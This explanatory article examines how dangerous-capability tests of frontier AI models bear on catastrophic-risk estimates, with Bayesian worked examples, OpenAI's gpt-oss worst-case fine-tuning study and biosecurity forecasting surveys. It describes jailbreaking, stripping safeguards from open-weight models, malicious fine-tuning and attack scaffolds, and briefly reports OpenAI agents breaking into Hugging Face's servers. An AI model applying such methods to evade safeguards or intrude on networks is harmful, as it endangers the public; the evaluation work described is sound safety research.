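# Do tests of dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models change estimates of catastrophic risk?

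## What does it mean for an experiment to change a risk estimate?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test these models for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties or severe economic damage, such as breaking into computer networks or growing a dangerous virus. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do or what harm follows once people have it. Developers use the results to choose safeguards and to decide whether to release a model. Many readers also take the results as evidence about how likely AI is to contribute to a catastrophe.

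Using a test result to estimate risk requires an inference, because a test yields a score and a risk estimate is a probability of harm over some period. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It identifies the step from demonstrated capability to estimated risk as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons.

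### From capability to harm

A model that solves a hacking puzzle on a practice server has shown a capability without harming anyone. People lose sight of this distinction between capability and harm when a result is dramatic. The Next Web (2026) drew it for a disputed account of a red-team exercise (a test in which the testers play the attacker) that pitted Anthropic's Mythos model against classified US networks. Even if the more dramatic version of the account is true, the exercise demonstrated the model's speed and was not evidence that anyone had suffered a breach.

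Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from using a model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it takes people as well as a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They then divide the performance of people with the model (HAI) by the performance of people without it (H):

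U = HAI / H

If 10% of participants finish a task with a search engine and 30% finish it with the model, U is 3. If nobody finishes without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, one success among ten assisted novices and none among ten unassisted ones would be enough to produce it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team reports rarely include a comparison group, so a reader learns that a model produced something dangerous but cannot tell how much the model added.

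Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little, even if the transcript looks alarming. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of what the model adds to both, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

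The answer also depends on the existing technology a model is compared with, which keeps changing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning the models that anyone can already download. That may be a sound reason to release one more model, but it does not settle whether AI as a whole has raised the risk. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous one, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the chance by 61%.

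The probability of harm itself depends on a whole chain of conditions. Somebody must intend the harm. That person or group needs the skill to form a workable plan, must obtain the materials, must carry out the work, and must then get past whatever defences stand in the way. For a rare event, the yearly probability is roughly a product:

P(harm in a year) ≈ N × P(plan) × P(materials) × P(execution) × P(defences fail)

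Here N is the expected number of serious attempts a year, and each probability assumes that the attempt has survived the earlier steps.

None of these numbers applies to all attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that testers should specify in advance which attacker they mean, and describes attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A state laboratory may gain almost nothing from a model that greatly helps an amateur. The laboratory may instead gain more than the amateur if the model's advice is useful only to someone who already knows how to act on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes access to information from operational skill because AI can help non-experts find biological information while their lack of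 practical laboratory skill remains a barrier. The size of that barrier is disputed, and the same review cites an analysis which argues that others have overstated it.

A model can also affect N. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance that a cyberattack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger, better defended victims. A test that measures only success rates would miss the last two.

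### Where the practice came from

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) is an early public account of this kind of testing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. They first defined threat models, which specified what information is dangerous, how pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be. The experts then questioned the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that covers public users, and learned to "jailbreak" it by phrasing requests to get around its refusals.

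The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a would-be attacker work faster than with internet access alone, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought the danger might become real within two to three years. It withheld the details as too sensitive. The experiment it most wanted to repeat measured how much faster people work towards harm with a model than with, for example, a search engine.

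By March 2025 Anthropic had run small experiments of that sort. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported on a year of work across four model releases. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school hacking challenges to nearly all of them. On a harder public set, it solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier. The models could not succeed alone on simulated networks of around 50 machines, but with purpose-built software tools they reproduced an attack resembling a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

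The biology results were also mixed. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a small controlled study, novices with the newest model wrote somewhat better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than novices without a model, but even the best assisted plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

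Anthropic concluded that models showed "early warning" signs in both fields but fell short of the level at which it would consider the risk to national security substantially elevated. It gave weight to barriers outside AI, such as equipment, physical constraints and human expertise. This judgement applied to the models of early 2025 and was soon out of date. Later that year, as Bengio and colleagues record, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had passed a threshold for help with such weapons. By September 2026, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from the same Anthropic red team, reported that models had become useful to people who want to misuse them for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons.

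The 2023 and 2025 posts do not give a probability. "Likely small" and "substantially elevated" indicate a direction, but a reader cannot work out from them how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was before the tests, or how much the tests changed that estimate.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Probability theory provides the standard way to make that change explicit. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing a new piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which links the two, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true.

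One example from outside AI is the scheme British assessors use to score newly arrived plants and animals for the threat they pose. *Notes on the mathematical basis of the UK Non-Native Organism Risk Assessment* (2008) gives an example in which 56% of threatening species and 40% of harmless ones score 4 on a component of the risk. The likelihood ratio is 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4, so the score is weak evidence of a threat, since harmless species get it nearly as often.

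The rule for updating is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An assessor who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.4 gives odds of 0.35, which is a probability of about 26%, so the score of 4 raises the estimate by six percentage points. The factor of 1.4 comes from comparing how often threats and non-threats get that score, not from how high the score sounds.

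### A worked example

The same rule applies to a test of an AI model. The table fills in the chain for one hypothetical kind of attacker, a small group with some training. All the numbers below are invented.

| Link in the chain | No help from AI | AI supplies a perfect plan | AI makes execution five times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Workable plan | 80% | 100% | 80% |
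| Materials obtained | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Successful execution | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Defences fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Probability of harm per year** | **0.2%** | **0.25%** | **1.0%** |

Say that a model gives "large uplift" if it raises the chance of successful execution from 5% to 25%. (Five is also the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example of the smallest effect a study should be big enough to catch.) Yearly harm is then 1.0% if the model gives large uplift and 0.2% if it does not. A researcher who thinks large uplift 20% likely should start from this estimate:

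0.20 × 1.0% + 0.80 × 0.2% = 0.36%

Now the researcher runs a test. It comes out positive 80% of the time if the model gives large uplift, and 30% of the time if it does not. False positives can occur because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, and a model may help with these but be of little use for the real thing. False negatives can occur because the testers prompted the model poorly or because it refused to answer. Some developers try to reduce false negatives with malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model further to make it as capable as possible at harmful tasks before they test it.

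Of 1,000 models about which the researcher is equally unsure, about 200 would give large uplift, and 160 of those would test positive. Of the other 800, 240 would also test positive. Since 160 of the 400 positive results would be correct, the probability of large uplift after a positive result is 40%. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer (0.25 × 0.80/0.30 is about 0.67, or 2 to 3). The 600 negative results would include 40 models that do give large uplift, so the probability of large uplift after a negative result is about 6.7%.

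After a positive result, yearly harm is

0.40 × 1.0% + 0.60 × 0.2% = 0.52%

and after a negative one it is

0.067 × 1.0% + 0.933 × 0.2% ≈ 0.25%

So the positive result doubles the probability of large uplift and raises the estimated harm by a bit under 50%. The negative result cuts the estimated harm by about 30%.

### Why the possible updates must balance

The researcher expects a positive result 40% of the time and a negative one 60% of the time. Weight the two new estimates accordingly and the old one comes back:

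0.40 × 0.52% + 0.60 × 0.253% ≈ 0.36%

For any test and any prior, the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the present estimate. If the average were higher, the researcher would already have grounds to raise the estimate and should do so without running the test.

A test can therefore raise the estimate only if it could also have lowered it. Someone who plans to treat a positive result as alarming and a negative one as meaningless has either made an arithmetic mistake or decided on the conclusion before the test. The same is true of a developer who would be reassured by a low score but would dismiss a high one as an artefact of the set-up.

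A negative result can lower a risk estimate even when the test is much better at showing danger than safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Read strictly, that seems to mean that test results can only raise the estimate. But consider a test that is positive 40% of the time when there is large uplift and only 2% of the time when there is not. A positive result raises the estimate from 0.36% to about 0.87%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.31%. Positive results occur in fewer than one case in ten, and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 0.36%. Krueger is right that a negative result here, although it lowers the estimate, does not bring it down to the 0.2% that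 would hold if large uplift were ruled out.

### How far one link can move the total

Suppose the test had been about planning instead, and the hypothesis was that the model supplies a perfect plan. In the table, yearly harm is 0.25% if that is true. With the same 20% prior and the same test, the estimate starts at 0.21% and rises to 0.22% after a positive result. Even certainty that the hypothesis is true would raise it only to 0.25%. The evidence is as strong as before, but it can barely change the estimate because the imagined attackers could already form a workable plan four times in five.

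Because the links' probabilities multiply, raising a link from probability p to certainty can multiply the total by at most 1/p. That limit is 1.25 for planning at 80% and 20 for execution at 5%. A very high test score on a link that was already likely to succeed can therefore matter less than a modest gain on the least likely link. Two people who agree about a test result can still disagree about the risk because they disagree about which link is least likely to succeed. The dispute over practical laboratory skill is a disagreement of this kind. Someone who puts the group's chance of execution at 50% starts with a much higher baseline risk, but thinks a model could at most double it by helping with laboratory work.

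Real risk models replace the invented entries with estimates from experts, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, and carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. A further doubt remains about the chain as a whole. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability needs a second term:

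P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If the researcher in the worked example allows a 10% chance that the chain has left out some important route to harm, and puts yearly harm at 1% in that case, the starting estimate goes from 0.36% to about 0.42%, before anyone has tested a model at all.

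## Why do developers make a model more dangerous in order to test it?

The invented test in the worked example missed one in five of the models that give large uplift. A real test can miss far more, because developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. When OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it did better than the experts.

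A model that always refuses scores zero whether or not it could have answered, so its score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the risk estimate. Testers therefore need to find the most a determined person could get from the model. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. In an enhancement experiment, researchers raise the model's ability in a dangerous field before they measure it.

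### Safeguards that users can remove

Refusals matter least for open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues describe how malicious users can undo the safety training, delete code meant to prevent harmful use, or train the model further for harmful work. The developer cannot see this happening or take the model back.

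RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which researchers found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism scored models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refuse to help terrorists. One of Meta's small models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 as released and about 3 in a version without its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards. However, the scores measure only willingness to help, and a small model without safeguards may give useless answers.

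Developers could avoid the problem by never publishing weights, but defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly classified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

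When users can reach a model only through the developer's service, the developer can monitor use and block accounts. But an attacker may still find a way around the model's refusals, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. To find out what the model could then help with, testers often use a helpful-only version, which does not refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses less often is not necessarily more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers much less often than its other models do, yet OpenAI put it in the same "High" category for hacking ability as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

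### What testers do to a model

Testers usually start by removing the model's refusals. They can then train it on problems from the dangerous field, or on harmless problems that need the same skills. Training aimed at harmful tasks is the malicious fine-tuning mentioned earlier. Testers can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and write software (a "scaffold") that organises its work and feeds results back to it. They can also let it attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt or the most common answer.

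Developers do all this to reduce false negatives. Suppose that, in the worked example, it raised the share of large-uplift models that test positive from 80% to 95%, and the false positive rate stayed at 30%. Of 1,000 models, 570 would test negative, and 10 of those would give large uplift. The probability of large uplift after a negative result would fall from 6.7% to 1.8%.

The drawback of enhancing a model is that testers may build something no realistic attacker could. If enhancement raised the false positive rate to 50%, a positive result would raise the probability of large uplift to only 32%, compared with 40% for the original test. The test's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on which attackers the testers are imitating.

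### The gpt-oss experiment

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, and they modified the model themselves as an attacker might.

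The researchers imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million ("7 figures"). This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. The original training of gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, reasoning that if they could not make the model dangerous enough, a weaker attacker could not either.

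"Dangerous enough" meant the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They also compared the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

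#### Biology

The researchers removed the refusals almost completely without damaging the model's general performance. They then trained it to solve biology problems and use a web browser, with extra material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it had been furthest behind human experts in early tests. The table gives the results on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert level | Enhanced gpt-oss against experts | Enhanced gpt-oss against o3 |
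|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

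Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Even after the targeted training, the model was still below expert level at finding errors in procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests and found that the enhanced model performed about as well as o3 on average.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not halved, did no better on the biology tests. This suggests that an attacker could not easily gain much by restoring the removed data.

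#### Hacking

In the cyber half of the study, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing, because the released model never refused on these tests. The researchers also trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or a code to recover a hidden string. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach.

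More attempts helped, but slowly. The researchers fitted their results to this formula:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail for the same reason. If p is 10%, twelve attempts would solve 72% of challenges when attempts are fully independent (α = 1), but only 31% when α is 0.5. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the real data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching for flaws in public code on a private machine, but an attacker on somebody's live network could hardly make them unnoticed.

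The researchers also ran five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 0% with hints as well.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after enhancement. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The ICLR 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends differently, saying that the results led the researchers to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

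Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that it would add little marginal risk, because on most biology tests some existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level. SecureBio found the enhanced gpt-oss about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, then the best open-weight model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was going on, and in OpenAI's own follow-up tests they were competitive with the enhanced gpt-oss. These releases by other companies lowered the apparent marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

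The other part of the case depends on o3. If enhanced gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is below High. The second premise is the weak one, because o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using. The judgment that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in written procedures.

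*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online commentary, questioned the "below High" rating. It put the chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight count as High at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but would prevent more deaths than it caused in the longer run. These are one person's guesses, but they quantify the risk, which the "below High" rating does not.

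### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine, although METR's own tally of those implemented comes to eight.

OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also added the training data on faulty procedures, which addressed METR's concern that the model had not been trained in the skill the High rating seemed to depend on. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria as an imperfect stand-in for real laboratory work. OpenAI refused, saying the test provided information the others did not.

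METR counts five of its six urgent requests as met. In the sixth, it asked OpenAI to specify what a model would have to score, and against which experts, to be classified as High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss fell short of o3 but cannot tell how far it fell short of High. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* criticizes developers more broadly for measuring safety privately against standards they set themselves.

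METR's review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. It also did not consider attackers with more money than the hypothetical one, or a biology company that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one passage from its account at OpenAI's request, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

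### Was that really the ceiling?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of it. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For instance, it included many code-breaking puzzles but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic. Harmful abilities may also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, in which case further training on large amounts of text could strengthen those abilities more than their method did.

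The researchers also lacked the resources to enhance the comparison models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This supports their claim about marginal risk, since the comparison models were probably closer to the enhanced gpt-oss than the scores suggest. It does not support their claim about absolute risk. If the researchers failed to bring out gpt-oss's full capabilities, the model is more capable than they reported.

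The basic scaffolds look like the most serious of these gaps, because Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, made a model's attacks succeed far more often by changing only the scaffold. Working at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, they built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. The best earlier system, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, captured at least one valuable target in 3 of the 40 networks. With their new toolkit, the same model did so in 37. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

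In the earlier systems, the model typed every command itself, got many of them wrong, and filled its memory with irrelevant output. With Incalmo, the model chooses the next large step, such as taking over a particular server, and a specialised program carries it out reliably. Other programs track the network and what the attacker already controls. Even Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, then succeeded on most networks, and Singer and colleagues found that this division of labour mattered more than model size.

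The toolkit deserves much of the credit. Experts wrote it, and it dealt only with software flaws that were already public. But an attacker benefits equally whether the success comes from the model or the toolkit, and the experts had to write the toolkit only once. Singer and colleagues published the code to help defenders, so others can use it without having their expertise. OpenAI's ranges were different networks, so the Incalmo results don't show that gpt-oss would have succeeded on them. They do show that a score of zero with basic tools is weak evidence about what the same model could do with good ones.

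Computing budgets raise the same doubt. OpenAI found that letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the biology scores, and that extra sampling at each step of a hacking task helped only slightly. But in work that Zhang cites, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that larger test budgets reveal higher success rates on cyber tasks, so the highest score that testers find depends partly on how much computing they use.

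### Small steps and newer models

Wallace and colleagues qualified their own argument by warning that small increases compound, so a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any single large step. They recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, one of the comparison models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The testers did not have to remove the model's safeguards first, because the safeguards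 did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models, which completed 28.5 steps on average. In a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did for about 20 of 41 flaws. The simulated network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the goal. But the two institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given initial access. OpenAI's 2025 tests used different ranges, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the general finding that models could not complete such an attack unaided no longer holds.

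The newer evidence is thinner for biology. RAND found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability, but stressed that getting information out of a model is one small step toward an attack. Neither RAND's account nor CAISI's describes training a model further in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so these newer models could be capable of more than the reported results show.

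The 2025 conclusion still stands for gpt-oss itself, since nothing in the 2026 results shows that the model was above High, and its marginal risk has presumably shrunk as stronger open models have appeared. But the conclusion covered one model and one set of methods, so it gives little reassurance about the open-weight models of 2026. In August 2026, for example, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* had judged an earlier version's chemical and biological abilities likely to be "high risk" before safeguards, and Meta released that version as a closed model with safeguards in place. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable, anyone who strips out its safeguards will have those abilities.

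## Did biology tests on paper raise the estimates?

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) collected real estimates of the two figures invented for the worked example, the baseline risk and how much a model would add to it. The study recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and wet-lab work (hands-on laboratory biology). All participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts, estimating the same probability assuming AI had reached a stated ability in tests run in early 2026. There were thirteen such scenarios.

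The experts' median estimate of the baseline risk was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% would mean about 14%.

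The fivefold rise in the median does not establish that the typical expert thought the risk would quintuple. Suppose three experts start at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and move to 1.5%, 0.6% and 2% respectively. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three experts only doubled their estimates.

The medians also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey in which a different group of 77 answered a similar question. Their median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, so the forecasters disagreed about the starting estimate by much more than the fivefold change that the test result was supposed to bring.

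The 2025 study also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that case, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, the first measure includes a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights. No such requirement prevents releases like Kimi K3, so the 0.4% applies to a world with stronger protections than today's.

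### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in the study was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss, developed it with academic researchers and the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image of what a researcher would see at the bench, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. eWeek reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. According to Anthropic, the experts answered questions within their own speciality, so breadth of knowledge alone does not explain the models' higher scores.

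The experts' score of 22% is better than it sounds because the marking is strict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a question of this type presents between four and ten statements, and the answer must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues.

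The format also limits what we can infer from a high score. A beginner in a real laboratory has no list of statements to choose from, and must first notice that something has gone wrong, then describe it well enough for a model to help.

The forecasters' scenario required AI to match the best of five teams, a higher bar than an individual virologist's score. Nobody had yet measured how well such teams did. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says that the researchers ran that comparison because of the forecasts. They found that o3 already matched the top team as of April 2025. The median participant had not expected this until after 2030. The Institute thought AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

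### What a conditional forecast commits its author to

Take an expert who said 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI passed the test. As in the worked example, the possible later estimates had to balance before the result came in:

0.3% = P(pass) × 1.5% + P(no pass) × (risk if no pass)

Since the last term cannot be negative, this expert must have thought a pass at most 20% likely. If the expert thought it 5% likely, the risk without a pass works out at about 0.24%. Once AI has passed, the 0.3% is out of date, because it gave most of its weight to the case in which AI failed. An expert who has learned nothing else should now say 1.5%. (The group's medians need not obey this formula, but each person's own answers must.)

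But the expert has usually also learned which system passed the test and when. People who imagine AI matching a team of virologists may picture a system that is also much better at related tasks, such as judging whether a plan is realistic. The system that passed was o3, a general-purpose product with many weaknesses. It passed at least five years earlier than the median forecast, which could mean that AI was advancing faster than the experts thought, or that the test was easier for AI than they thought and so a poorer sign of danger. The first explanation supports moving to 1.5% or perhaps higher, while the second supports an estimate below that.

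Forecasters can still change their estimates later, but anyone who stays at 0.3% has to explain why. They can reasonably say that the test turned out to be a worse measure than they had assumed, as long as they give reasons, but it is less acceptable to find the test unconvincing only after AI has passed it.

AI has probably met a second condition too, but the expert shouldn't multiply by five again. Both results mainly indicate that models know a lot of applied virology, so someone who has already raised their estimate to 1.5% because of the first result has counted most of what the second adds.

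Perrigo (2025) publicized the fivefold rise almost at once, reporting in TIME's *In the Loop* that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year before. The survey that Parry and colleagues describe did not find this rise. Its 77 respondents made their forecasts after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median was still 0.3%, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys asked different people, so this does not show that anybody revised a forecast. But it suggests that the 1.5% is better evidence of how much risk experts think a capability would imply than of how much risk they now believe there is.

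### What novices get out of a model

The VCT measures how a model answers alone, but an attack needs a person who can use the answers. Early tests of people using models were small and mostly about planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes two of them. In 2023, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training explored how a model could help them plan an attack, without a comparison group. RAND then randomly assigned teams drawn from 45 participants to use the internet alone or the internet and a model. The plans of the teams with a model did not score significantly higher.

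Developers added little to this evidence. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six developers it covers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The assisted group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

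Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and SecureBio, published a broader trial in February 2026, conducted entirely on computers. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people with technical training and programming experience did longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Participants with models could use several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

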